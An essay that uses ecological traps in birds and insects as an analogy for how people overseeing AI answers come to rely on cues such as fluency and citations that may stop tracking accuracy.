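# Ecological traps in human oversight of AI: when the cues people trust stop tracking reliability

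## Ecological traps and the cues people use to judge AI answers

An ecological trap is a poor habitat that animals choose at least as readily as a better one within reach because a cue misleads them. Biologists use the idea to explain why birds, insects and other animals sometimes settle where they breed badly. It may also help explain mistakes people make with artificial intelligence. People reading an AI system's answer usually cannot see whether it is right, so they judge it by visible features such as smooth prose, a confident tone or a list of citations. These features may or may not indicate that an answer is right, and people may keep relying on them after they stop being useful.

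One of the best-documented traps involves the indigo bunting, a small migratory songbird that nests in shrubby forest openings in the eastern United States. Buntings favour edges, where open ground meets trees. In the past, those edges mostly bordered short-lived gaps left by natural disturbance, which may have held few predators. The edges of clearings cut by people have much the same vegetation, but nest predators gather there. Weldon and Haddad (2005), in *The effects of patch shape on indigo buntings*, tested whether the birds' preference for edges leads them to nest in worse habitat. They used eight blocks of pine forest at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, each with three unconnected clearings. All the clearings had the same area, but some were rectangles and others had projecting wings that gave them 50 percent more edge.

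For her thesis, *The effects of patch shape and connectivity on nest site selection* (2004), Weldon found 106 bunting nests in these clearings over two summers. Females raised an average of 1.99 fledglings each per season in the rectangular clearings and 1.30 in the winged ones. The difference arose early in the season, when a nest had about a 59 percent chance of surviving to fledging in a rectangular clearing and about a 27 percent chance in a winged one. Yet the birds did not avoid the winged clearings. Older males, which can push younger ones off a territory, made up a larger share of the males there. Of the birds Weldon ringed, 53 percent of the 19 in winged clearings and 28 percent of the 18 in rectangular ones returned to the same type of clearing the next year. The difference in return rates could be chance (p = 0.067), and the two types of clearing held similar numbers of buntings,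 so the evidence that the birds prefer the worse habitat is mostly the ages of the males.

Edges are not a trap for buntings in every forest. Woodward, Fink and Thompson (2001), in *Edge Effects and Ecological Traps*, studied five shrubland species in the Missouri Ozarks. Buntings there also preferred to nest near edges, but predators did not take more nests in the places that birds preferred, so the edges were apparently harmless.

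### Kinds of trap

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, trace the term "ecological trap" to a study of ducks. In *Ducks nesting in association with gulls*, Dwernychuk and Boag (1972) spent three years watching ducks that nested among gulls on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta. The gulls kept other egg-eating birds away, and Dwernychuk and Boag estimated that over 90 percent of nests would have hatched if they had not trapped and handled the ducks. Judged by hatching alone, the islands would have seemed like excellent habitat. But many ducklings died in their first week. More died where there were more gulls, and none survived where the gulls approached 500 pairs.

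Most later work starts from the definition in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002), which says that animals fall into an ecological trap when they make "poor habitat choices based on cues that correlated formerly with habitat quality". The animal's rule for choosing habitat worked, perhaps for thousands of generations, until people suddenly altered the environment and the cue stopped indicating what it used to. Robertson and Hutto add that an animal that cannot tell bad habitat from good, and settles in both equally often, is also in a trap, though a milder one than an animal that prefers the bad habitat.

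Animals use cues to choose more than habitat. Schlaepfer and colleagues use the term *evolutionary trap* for the same error in any behaviour, including feeding, mating and migration. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, leave their nests at night and find the ocean by heading for the light of the open horizon. Lamps on beachfront buildings can draw them inland instead, where they are unlikely to survive. This is an evolutionary trap but not an ecological one, because the hatchlings are choosing a direction rather than a place to live.

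An animal can also make the opposite mistake and pass up something good because the expected cue is missing. Gilroy and Sutherland's *Beyond ecological traps* (2007) pointed out that biologists had rarely discussed this case, and Patten and Kelly's *Habitat selection and the perceptual trap* (2010) named it the *perceptual trap*. Patten and Kelly's main example was the lesser prairie-chicken, a ground-nesting bird of the southern Great Plains. Ranchers spray herbicide on its grassland to thin out the shrubs and make room for grass. Females then avoid the sprayed land, although those that nest there succeed about as often as the rest.

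### Why people judge AI answers by cues

Suppose a magazine editor asks an AI system for a one-page summary of a 90-page government report. The editor can read the summary in three minutes, but it contains about twenty factual claims, and finding each one in the report takes perhaps five minutes. A full check would take more than an hour and a half, which is most of the time the summary was meant to save. The editor is an *overseer*, a person who must decide whether to accept, check or reject an AI system's output. The editor wants to know whether the summary is correct, but can see at a glance only that it reads well, contains no hedges and gives page numbers. Each of these is a *cue*, an observable feature that a person uses to judge something they cannot observe directly.

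Animals rely on cues for a similar reason. Robertson and Hutto explain that a bird has to pick its nest site before it can know how many young will survive there, so it has to judge the site by something else. The editor could find the answer in the 90 pages, but that takes more work than reading the summary. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes a model of how people vet what others tell them. Because deep checking takes effort, people begin it only when their suspicion of a claim crosses a threshold. If this is right, cues have most of their effect before any checking starts, by determining which claims people check.

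People judged online text this way long before chatbots. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) describes a survey in which B. J. Fogg asked 2,500 people what they noticed when deciding whether to trust a website. The most common answer was its "design look". A well-designed page can still contain false information. The paper warns that some cues lead people to trust content that doesn't deserve it, but acknowledges that nobody can scrutinise everything they read.

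Using cues can therefore be sensible. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), a study of how readers judge AI-written text, cites earlier psychological work on people who judge by how easily something comes to mind. This shortcut can work well when ease corresponds to real properties of the environment. An editor can sensibly trust summaries with page numbers as long as they are right more often than those without, but the editor may not notice when that changes.

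### Terms for describing reliance

Suppose the editor receives 100 AI summaries over a few months and 80 of them are correct. The system's *reliability*, which is how often its output is correct on the task at hand, is 80 percent. Fifty of the summaries give page numbers, and 45 of those are correct, compared with 35 of the 50 without page numbers.

*Cue validity* is how well a cue separates correct output from incorrect output. Page numbers have some validity here, since summaries with them are right 90 percent of the time and summaries without them 70 percent. *Cue use* is how strongly a person's judgment follows the cue, whether or not the cue is valid. An editor who accepts every summary with page numbers and rejects every one without them uses the cue as strongly as possible, while a colleague who never looks at page numbers doesn't use it at all.

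Now suppose the developer releases a new version. It still gets 80 of 100 summaries right, but page numbers no longer help identify them, since 40 of the 50 summaries with page numbers are correct and so are 40 of the 50 without. Cue validity has fallen to zero, while reliability is unchanged. If the editor keeps to the old rule, they now accept ten wrong summaries instead of five and reject 40 correct ones instead of 35. Accepting wrong output is *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct output is *under-reliance*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) illustrates over-reliance with a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis. Both kinds of error have increased, but a figure for overall accuracy would not show this because it is still 80%.

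*Calibration* is how closely stated or felt confidence in answers matches how often they are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust. An editor who feels 80 percent sure of every one of the 100 summaries is perfectly calibrated, because 80 of them are correct, but has no discrimination and could not say which 20 to send back. A general warning that "AI makes mistakes" might improve an overconfident editor's calibration by lowering their confidence from 95 percent to 80, but it would not help them find any of the errors. An editor can also be poorly calibrated but have some discrimination, trusting the summaries far too much on average while feeling slightly less sure about the ones that turn out to be wrong.

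People can learn. If a reader complains that page 41 of the report doesn't contain the cited material, the editor has received *outcome feedback*, which is information that arrives after a judgment and shows whether the output was right. If the editor then stops treating page numbers as a sign of accuracy, that is *recalibration*, a change in how a person interprets a cue in response to experience.

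### The bunting and the editor compared

With these terms the animal case can be set beside the human one.

| Part of the trap | Indigo bunting | Overseer of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat | A clearing in which to nest | An answer on which to rely |
| Cue | Length of forest edge | Fluent prose, stated confidence, citations |
| Quality | Fledglings raised per female | Whether the answer is correct |
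| Choice | Settling in a winged clearing when a rectangular one is available | Accepting the answer when a more accurate source is within reach |
| Loss | 1.30 fledglings in a season instead of 1.99 | A printed error, or a wrong treatment |

The row on choice matters because a situation is a trap only if a better option is available. A bird that nests in a bad place because every good place is taken has not fallen into a trap. Likewise, an editor who has the AI summary and no other way to learn what the report says may be using the best source available. In the editor's case, a better option could be the report itself, another system, a colleague who knows the subject, or a second answer that is plainer and more accurate.

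The perceptual trap also has a human counterpart. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made readers think they were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. A reader who rejects a correct headline because of its label makes roughly the same mistake as the prairie-chicken.

The analogy is looser in other respects. Accepting an answer is not strictly a choice of habitat, and the wider term "evolutionary trap" would cover it better. The ecological trap is still the more useful model because it compares two options open to the same animal: the one it takes and the one that serves it better. The bunting also loses its own young, whereas the editor's mistake may harm readers who never write in, and an overseer who does not feel the loss has less reason to change. People learn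 many of their cues at school and work rather than inheriting them, and others can tell them when a cue has stopped being reliable, so they should be easier to free from a trap than birds. However, developers train AI systems towards what readers prefer, whereas a forest edge does not change to suit buntings.

The comparison is therefore an analogy, and it could turn out to be a poor one. Showing that overseers are in a trap would take the kind of evidence biologists require for animals, namely that people accept answers with a certain cue at least as readily as answers without it, even though the answers with the cue are wrong more often. No study appears to have applied the biologists' tests to people checking AI output. This is not very surprising, since researchers have used the concept almost exclusively for other species, as *Evolution of the polycrisis*, a paper on traps in human societies,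 notes. Those who study people tend to speak of "evolutionary mismatch" instead, and the paper suggests that this habit may have kept them from looking closely at the cues involved. *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse* does apply a similar idea to AI, which it compares to the plastic bags that sea turtles swallow in place of jellyfish, but it is about people mistakenly believing that a machine is conscious rather than accepting wrong answers.

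The closest work is on the "fluency trap", a term that two 2026 papers use somewhat differently. *Eroding the Truth-Default* uses it for judging where a text came from by its fluency and detail rather than by a verified source. *Beyond "Made with AI"* uses it for continuing to trust fluent text as though it still took effort to produce. Neither definition requires that the reader had a better option, as a biologist's definition of a trap would. In an experiment reported in the second paper, readers with no other signals to go by gave fluent but false AI text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .43). This resembles the milder kind of trap, in which an animal settles in good and bad habitat alike, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The experiment also started from text already known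 to be fluent and false, so it doesn't measure how often fluent text from current models is false in ordinary use. Whether fluency is worth following for the editor depends on that rate.

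## How field studies show that animals are trapped, and why learning often fails to free them

Finding animals in a bad habitat does not prove that they are in a trap, since other animals may already have taken every better one. According to Robertson and Hutto, a study must show that the animals prefer the suspect habitat to another available one, or find the two equally attractive. It must also show that their fitness, meaning how well they survive or reproduce, is lower in the suspect habitat.

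Robertson and Hutto call the milder kind of trap, in which animals settle in both habitats alike, an *equal-preference trap*. A trap that animals prefer is a *severe trap*, which does more damage to a population because it draws animals out of good habitat. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) describes an equal-preference trap in the Negev Desert, where a land-reclamation project planted trees on ground that had never had any. The trees attracted predatory birds, which hunt from perches, and the birds reduced the numbers of a critically endangered lizard. The lizards ignore trees when choosing where to live, so the planted ground looked as good to them as before.

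Preference is the hardest of the three to measure. Many biologists have inferred it from the number of animals in a habitat, which can mislead because dominant birds may hold the best territories and force the rest to crowd elsewhere. *Detecting ecological traps in human-altered landscapes* (2023), a study of thick-billed longspurs in Montana's crop fields and native prairie, explains how the order of arrival can distinguish preference from exclusion. If these songbirds settled in the crops first, that would suggest they preferred crops, but if they settled there only after the prairie had filled up, the crops would be taking the overflow and would not be a trap.

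Robertson and Hutto list four signs of preference besides early arrival. Dominant animals hold more of the preferred habitat, and animals that live there are more likely to return the next year. The population in preferred habitat stays fairly steady from year to year, while less preferred habitat fills up only in crowded years. The fourth sign is which habitat animals choose when an experiment offers them a direct choice. Each field measure can mislead by itself (early arrivals may be older birds with different needs), so Robertson and Hutto recommend using several together.

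Like a count of nests, a count of chatbot users doesn't show that people prefer the chatbot to a more accurate source, since their employer may require the chatbot or the better source may cost money.

### Insects that lay eggs on roads

The clearest traps involve insects that grow up in water and must find it again as adults to breed. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. For most of the insects' history, almost nothing else on land reflected light this way, so polarised light was a reliable sign of water. Dark, smooth artificial surfaces such as asphalt, glass and solar panels now polarise light too, often more strongly than water does.

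*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports fieldwork at a road that runs within a few metres of a mountain creek, about 30 km from Budapest. Every year, mayflies from the creek swarm and mate above the road and lay their eggs on it, even when it is dry. A female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and every egg that lands on the asphalt dies.

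To find out what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid large sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many insects landed on a patch ten centimetres square in 30 seconds. In fourteen counts on one evening in May 1996, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, ten on shiny white plastic and four on aluminium foil. All three surfaces were at the same temperature, so warmth did not explain the difference. In a test the following year with another species, 241 mayflies landed on the shiny black plastic and one on a matt black cloth, so darkness did not explain it either. A slightly shiny black cloth, which polarises light weakly, came in between, with 38 landings in one series of counts against 217 on the plastic.

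These results show which cue the mayflies follow, but not how many females would choose the road over real water, because the creek was not one of the surfaces tested. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, came closer to that comparison by including surfaces that polarise light about as much as water does. On lawns beside five tributaries of the Hudson River, they set out trays painted white, black and three shades of grey, and filled with salad oil. The white tray polarised 16 percent of the light it reflected and the black one 99 percent, while natural water ranges from about 30 to 80 percent. They placed a row of trays at 5, 10 and 50 metres from each river and rearranged the trays within each row every 20 minutes so that no shade could benefit from its position.

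The trays caught 6,720 aquatic flies from twelve families, seven of which were common enough to analyse. Overall, all seven favoured the two darkest trays, which polarised light more strongly than any natural water. Ten metres from the river, though, biting midges and long-legged flies seemed to avoid the darkest tray, and distance from the water changed the responses of several families in different ways. Still, most of these flies behaved as if more polarisation always meant better water, a rule that was safe as long as water was the most polarising surface around.

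Robertson and colleagues did not measure what happens to eggs laid on artificial surfaces, but relied on earlier studies showing that the eggs dry out and die. Together, the two experiments make a strong case for an ecological trap, because the insects prefer the artificial surface even though breeding there fails completely and water is close by.

Robertson and Hutto's 2006 review had already accepted the mayflies as one of five demonstrated traps.

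| Animal | Trap | Evidence of preference | Cost | Kind of trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | Asphalt roads | Choice experiment | All eggs die | Severe |
| Dragonflies | Pools of crude or waste oil | Choice experiment | The insects stick to the oil and die | Severe |
| Indigo bunting | Clearings with extra forest edge | Older males, more returning birds | Fewer fledglings | Severe |
| Blackcap | Plantations of black locust, an introduced tree | Birds settled there first | Predators took more nests | Severe |
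| Chestnut-collared longspur | Fields of an introduced plant | Males arrived equally early in both habitats | Predators took more nests, and chicks grew more slowly | Equal-preference |

The review rated the evidence for the first three as strong and for the last two as weak. These ratings depend on whether the researchers had more than one plot of each habitat, not on how firmly they established preference. The bunting study rates as strong because it used many clearings, even though its evidence that the birds prefer the worse ones is thinner than that from the insects.

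Researchers have explained the mistake in other well-known examples better than they have measured it. Plastic floating in the sea gives off dimethyl sulfide, which seabirds smell to find food. Greggor and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, use this to explain why many seabird species are prone to eating plastic, since a bird that relies on a narrow set of cues can make mistakes when one of them is misleading. But a shared smell alone does not meet Robertson and Hutto's criteria. A study would also have to show how readily the birds take plastic when real prey is available, and how much eating it reduces their survival or breeding.

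### How common traps are

The five cases in the table came from a search of 45 papers, published up to 2005, whose authors had claimed to find a trap or which other biologists had cited as showing one. Only eight of the papers measured preference reasonably. Eighteen relied on density. Another five used artificial nests, which researchers put out to see how often predators raid them. Because no bird chose these nests, they can't show what birds prefer. Even the duck study that gave ecological traps their name didn't measure preference.

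Measuring a preference was not always enough to show a trap. Goldeneye ducks, for example, clearly preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge but suffered no detectable harm there. Robertson and Hutto concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. They added that many of the 45 studies were not designed to test for traps, so failing the criteria did not make them bad studies.

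A year later, *Empirical evidence for ecological traps* (2007) went further and argued that no study had demonstrated a trap in the strict sense, which it defined as "a preference for sink and an avoidance of source habitat". A *sink* is a habitat where animals die faster than they reproduce, so its population lasts only as long as newcomers keep arriving. A *source* produces a surplus of animals that can move elsewhere. The paper attributed the lack of evidence partly to poor measures of preference and fitness, and partly to the absence of studies that followed individual animals. It proposed first finding out which habitat features go with individual success, then which features individuals prefer. Its example, a long-term study of northern wheatears in Sweden, found a mismatch between the two.

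This is partly a disagreement about definitions. Robertson and Hutto treat a trap as a mistake that individuals make, so buntings count as trapped when they raise 1.30 fledglings where they could have raised 1.99. Under the stricter definition, a biologist would also need to know whether 1.30 is too few to replace the adults that die. Mayflies on asphalt come closer to meeting that definition, because no egg survives on the road, which makes it a sink. However, Kriska and colleagues saw females laying in the creek as well as on the road, so the mayflies were not avoiding the source.

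Hale and Swearer (2016), in *Ecological traps*, reviewed the field again almost a decade later and pointed to a related gap. Most researchers had studied how traps affect behaviour in a few neighbouring patches of habitat. Wildlife managers care more about whether a trap makes a whole population decline, and such small studies are poorly suited to answering that.

By 2018 the list of known traps had grown to more than 50, according to Robertson and colleagues, who wrote that biologists had recognised every one only after people had created it by accident. Robertson, who had co-written the cautious review of 2006, had already called traps "increasingly common" in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (Robertson and Chalfoun, 2016). Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reported that traps affect a wide range of animals, including important pollinators, species that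 people eat, and many that are already threatened.

The growing list of known traps shows that they are not a curiosity, but it can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the places where biologists looked for traps and found none. A review that gathers every study of one suspected cause can be more informative. Stinson and Pejchar (2017) did this for introduced plants and breeding songbirds, looking at how often the plants help the birds breed and how often they harm them. The plants are a trap only if they harm the birds and the birds find them at least as attractive as the alternatives. The review also covers only one cause and one group of birds, and researchers probably tend to look where they already suspect a problem.

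Swearer, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*, noted that marine scientists had paid ecological traps little attention. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025) has since described a potential trap in which young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their own species were living there.

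Good evidence also takes a lot of work to gather. *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* (Courtois, Garant and colleagues, 2021) used ten years of records from 400 nest boxes to test whether tree swallows in southern Québec choose poor nest sites. Traps exist, but nobody knows what share of misleading cues produce them.

### Why animals don't learn their way out

Nearly all animals can learn, but Greggor and colleagues argue that many traps are hard to learn from, even for clever animals. To learn, an animal has to perceive the cue, respond to it, experience an outcome, and then adjust its behaviour accordingly. If any of these steps fails, it will keep making the same mistake.

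An animal may never perceive the cue it needs. Fathead minnows can learn to recognise a new predator by sight, but in murky water they don't see it well enough to learn. Animals may also perceive a cue but ignore it because it wasn't useful in the past. For example, in species for which a warm winter did not predict an early spring, animals ignore winter warmth and time their breeding by day length. If the climate changes so that warmth does predict an early spring, they still don't tend to pay attention to it.

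An animal that approaches something bad may suffer for it and learn, but one that avoids something good gets no new information. This makes the perceptual trap especially hard to escape. A prairie-chicken that keeps away from sprayed grassland will never discover that it could have nested there successfully. Similarly, an editor who discards every text labelled as AI-generated will not find out how many were accurate.

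An animal can escape this problem by occasionally trying the option it normally avoids, which biologists call *sampling*. Greggor and colleagues describe models in which an animal can stick with a familiar, mediocre food or try another whose quality varies. Sampling the second food can be worthwhile even if it is worse on average, as long as it is sometimes very good and trying it does little harm. If the food's quality changes very quickly, what the animal learns is soon out of date, and if it hardly ever changes, frequent sampling wastes effort. Animals should therefore be most willing to sample if their ancestors lived where conditions changed moderately and mistakes did little harm. They should be wary of new foods, even safe ones, where many foods are poisonous.

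At the third step, some animals do not survive the outcome or never face the choice again. Greggor and colleagues call these cases *single-opportunity traps*. Adult mayflies, for example, live for only 24 to 48 hours and the females die as they release their eggs, according to Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge*, so a female that lays her eggs on a road cannot learn from the mistake.

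In other cases the animal survives but does not see what happened. Many frogs lay their eggs in a pond and leave. If a warmer climate dries the pond before the tadpoles can get out, the mother does not see it and has no reason to choose a deeper pond next time. The outcome can also come too late for the animal to connect it with what it did, as when a house finch feeds beside a sick bird and falls ill afterwards. Or it can come too quickly. A train may reach an animal on the track so soon after the first warning that the animal has no time to respond.

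Like the frog, an editor checking AI summaries has often moved on to the next one before anyone notices a mistake in the last.

Learning can itself lead an animal into a trap when the outcome it learns from is misleading. Gannets soon learn to follow fishing boats, where they find plenty of discarded fish with little effort, but the discards are poor food for their chicks. To stop, the adults would have to learn to avoid something that rewards them every time.

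An animal used to uneven results may not change its behaviour even after a clear run of bad outcomes. If a bird has always found food in a certain patch, a single empty visit strongly suggests that something has changed. But if it has found food there on only six visits in ten, it should expect two empty visits in a row about one time in six (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) even when nothing has changed. It may reasonably treat them as bad luck and come back. Psychologists use the term *partial reinforcement effect* for animals' tendency to persist longer with an option that used to reward them only some of the time. Someone who already expects one AI answer in five to be wrong faces the same difficulty, since a few extra errors look much like the usual ones.

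### Replacing an old response

The fourth step, adjusting, is itself hard when the old response used to work. Psychologists study this through *reversal learning*. In a typical experiment, an animal learns that only one of two options brings food, and then the experimenter swaps them without warning. Wild animals face a similar reversal when farmers begin spraying a dangerous pesticide on a crop the animals have long eaten safely.

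Animals from honeybees to primates can learn a reversal, in which the rewarded and unrewarded options are swapped, but Greggor and colleagues identify several abilities that affect how easily they do it. One is inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. An animal that keeps going to the old option has little chance to learn that the other is now rewarded. In several species, individuals with better inhibitory control also tend to be better at reversals, although the two abilities seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Memory helps too, because an animal that remembers earlier swaps has reason to expect another. An animal that still occasionally samples the unrewarded option will also notice sooner when it starts to yield a reward.

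Individuals of the same species may also differ. One proposal is that bold animals learn quickly to exploit new opportunities but are slower to reverse what they have learned, while cautious ones notice changes sooner. Greggor and colleagues consider this plausible but probably too simple.

To escape some traps, an animal has to stop relying on one kind of cue and start using another, for example by timing its breeding by temperature instead of day length. This is called *set shifting*, and it is harder than reversal, in which the animal keeps using the same kind of cue but swaps what it treats as good and bad. In several mammals the two involve different brain regions, and old rats are worse at set shifting than young ones. Biologists know little about how often set shifting happens in the wild, although it may be the only way out of many traps.

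The difference also matters for the editor whose AI summaries sometimes give page numbers. After the new version came out, summaries with and without page numbers were right equally often. Reversing the old rule and trusting those without page numbers would help only if they had become the more accurate kind. The editor would have to look for a different cue, such as whether the first page cited contains the claim.

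Some animals do learn to avoid a new danger. Cane toads, which people introduced to Australia, are poisonous, and a large one can kill a northern quoll, a small meat-eating marsupial. A small toad tastes bad but is not fatal. According to Greggor and colleagues, a quoll can eat a small toad, survive, and then avoid large ones. The quoll gets clear feedback on its own choice, and animals generally learn quickly to avoid foods that have made them ill. It must also *generalise*, applying what it learned from the small toad to a much bigger one that it has never tasted. This learning depends on meeting a small toad first, because a quoll that starts with a large one is unlikely to survive.

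## How a good cue becomes worthless or misleading, in theory

A quoll can learn to avoid toads because their taste is a dependable sign of poison. People judging AI answers also need an observable sign that depends on whether the answer is right, and they have to interpret it correctly. Psychologists study both requirements with the *lens model*. According to *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025), Fritz Heider introduced the idea and his colleague Egon Brunswik developed it to study how people perceive properties such as size and distance.

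The model puts the truth on one side and a person's judgment on the other, with the cues between them like a lens. A cue's validity is how closely it is related to the truth, and cue use is how closely the judgment is related to the cue. Researchers usually measure accuracy as the correlation between the judgments and the truth, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. In a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

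With enough judgments, researchers can also work out why someone is accurate or inaccurate. They fit one equation that predicts the truth from the cues, and another that predicts the person's judgments from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out how the two combine:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

*Re* is predictability, or how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth. *Rs* is consistency, or how closely the person follows their own rule. *G* is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, which is high when the person's weights are close to those that best predict the truth. *C* captures anything the equations leave out that affects both the truth and the judgment. When *C* is zero, accuracy is the product of the other three.

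Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks. On average, matching was 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80, but accuracy was only 0.55. Accuracy depends on the product of the three, so moderate weaknesses in each can greatly reduce it.

The equation also shows that a cue can become either worthless or misleading. Suppose an editor relies on a single cue and C is zero. Matching is then 1 if the editor reads the cue the right way round and −1 if they read it backwards. If predictability is 0.8 and consistency is 0.9, the editor's accuracy is 0.72. If predictability then drops to 0.1, accuracy falls to 0.09. The cue is now nearly worthless, and using it more carefully will barely help. If the relationship instead reverses at its original strength, so that the cue marks wrong answers, accuracy becomes −0.72. The cue is now misleading, and applying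 the old rule more consistently makes the editor less accurate.

*Judgment analysis* estimates the weight a person gives each cue from many of their judgments, because asking people which cues they use is not reliable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies this approach to people evaluating AI responses, notes that people have real but partial insight into their own rules. What people report can also differ from what they do because they judge inconsistently, or because the researcher measured a different feature from the one people had in mind.

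In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) adapt the lens model to people judging AI systems. They propose that people can assess a system accurately only if relevant cues are available and they notice those cues and use them properly. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, a model's answers vary across repeated attempts when it is wrong but stay the same when it is right. An editor who asks each question only once will miss this cue, even though it is valid.

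### A worked example

Suppose a person answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Of their answers, 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones are fluent, which makes 56 fluent right answers and 9 fluent wrong ones. A fluent answer is therefore right 56 times in 65, or 86 percent of the time. A reader who accepts every fluent answer and rejects the rest accepts 9 wrong answers and rejects the other 21.

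Suppose a language model also gets 70 of the 100 right but writes 98 percent of its answers fluently, whether they are right or wrong. A fluent answer from the model is right 70 percent of the time, the same as any other answer it gives. The same reader now accepts about 29 wrong answers, although the model is as reliable as the person. If a better model gets 95 right and is just as fluent, the reader accepts about 5 wrong ones.

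| Source | Right answers in 100 | Fluent answers | Share of fluent answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 65 | 86% | 9 | 14 |
| Model | 70 | 98 | 70% | 29 | 1 |
| Better model | 95 | 98 | 95% | 5 | 2 |

Fluency is equally worthless as a cue for both models, yet the reader makes fewer mistakes with the better model than with the person. A worthless cue therefore does not always lead to more mistakes, but it does leave the reader less able to notice wrong answers. The reader catches 70 percent of the person's wrong answers because they read badly, but only 2 percent of either model's.

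Fluency could also become misleading. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 answers right, and writes fluently in 80 percent of its right answers and 95 percent of its wrong ones. This might happen if it adds clumsy caveats only where it has looked something up. Its fluent answers would then be right 66 percent of the time and its plain ones 90 percent. A reader who trusts fluent answers more would do better to ignore fluency, and better still to trust fluent answers less than plain ones.

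None of these cases is yet a trap, because the reader has had only one source at a time. Suppose the reader of the first model also has a second source that writes plainly but is right 80 percent of the time. If they accept everything from whichever source they choose, they will accept 30 wrong answers in 100 from the polished source and 20 from the plain one. If they prefer the polished source because of its polish, they meet Robertson and Hutto's criteria for a severe trap, since it is the worse of the two. If they use both equally often, they accept 25 wrong answers in 100 and are in an equal-preference trap.

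Fluency doesn't help the reader tell which of the polished source's answers are right. It also misleads a reader choosing between the two sources, because the more fluent one is less reliable. If the polished model improves to 95 percent accuracy, a reader who still prefers it is no longer in a trap. For the preference to be a trap, the plain source must also be the better choice after accounting for the reader's time. If the plain source takes an hour to answer a trivial question, choosing the quick, polished one may be sensible.

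### Costly signals and vigilance

Fluency in a person's answers is a sign of understanding because people find it easier to write well about what they understand. *Beyond "Made with AI"* explains this with *costly signalling theory*, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only when it is too hard to fake.

Suppose a clear, well-organised report takes an expert two hours to write and a bluffer twenty, because the bluffer has to learn the subject first. If each would work up to ten hours to be believed, only the expert will write the report. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*, because each type of source acts differently and the reader can tell them apart. If a language model lets both produce the report in a minute, both will, and the reader will no longer be able to tell from the report who is the expert.

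Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people also have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against being misinformed. They consider this vigilance the opposite of blind trust, but a condition of ordinary trust. Similarly, people can walk calmly through a crowded street because they keep some attention on where others are going.

Vigilance towards a source involves judging whether it is competent and whether it is benevolent, meaning that it intends to share what it knows. Ideally, people would make these judgments separately for each topic and occasion, but that takes effort, so they often rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

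In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), Sperber argues that listeners' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. Speakers gain less from lying if listeners catch them and stop believing them. On this view, cues such as confidence stay informative among people partly because listeners punish those who misuse them.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier has used the theory of vigilance to argue that people are hard to deceive. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* accepts this for human communication but argues that it doesn't carry over to AI. A person who speaks confidently risks their reputation if they are wrong, whereas a model has no reputation at risk in any particular answer. This contrast may be slightly overstated, since the company that makes the model has a reputation to lose. But that reputation depends on the product as a whole,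 so it does little to help a reader decide whether to believe one confident paragraph.

### Maynard's argument

The fullest statement of why AI might get past people's vigilance comes from Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation or an obvious motive to mislead. If they find none, they provisionally accept it.
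2. In a person, fluency and helpfulness are informative because they take effort. Speaking fluently about a difficult subject usually requires organised knowledge, and helping someone takes time and attention.
3. A language model really is fluent and helpful, and it has no personal interest in whether the reader believes it. It is not faking any of these properties.
4. But fluency and helpfulness cost the model almost nothing, so they don't carry the information they would carry in a person.
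5. Readers can't see how cheap these properties are, because the text looks like something that took an expert real work.
6. The text therefore gives readers no reason for doubt, and they may accept it by default.

Maynard calls such properties "honest non-signals" because the model really has them, but they don't indicate what they would in a human.

The fifth step is meant to answer the objection that people already discount signals that are easy to produce, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. Maynard replies that people discount these claims because anyone can see that they are easy to make and that the advertiser wants to sell something. A chatbot has no visible motive of this kind, and it tailors its answer to the reader's question, which would take a person some effort.

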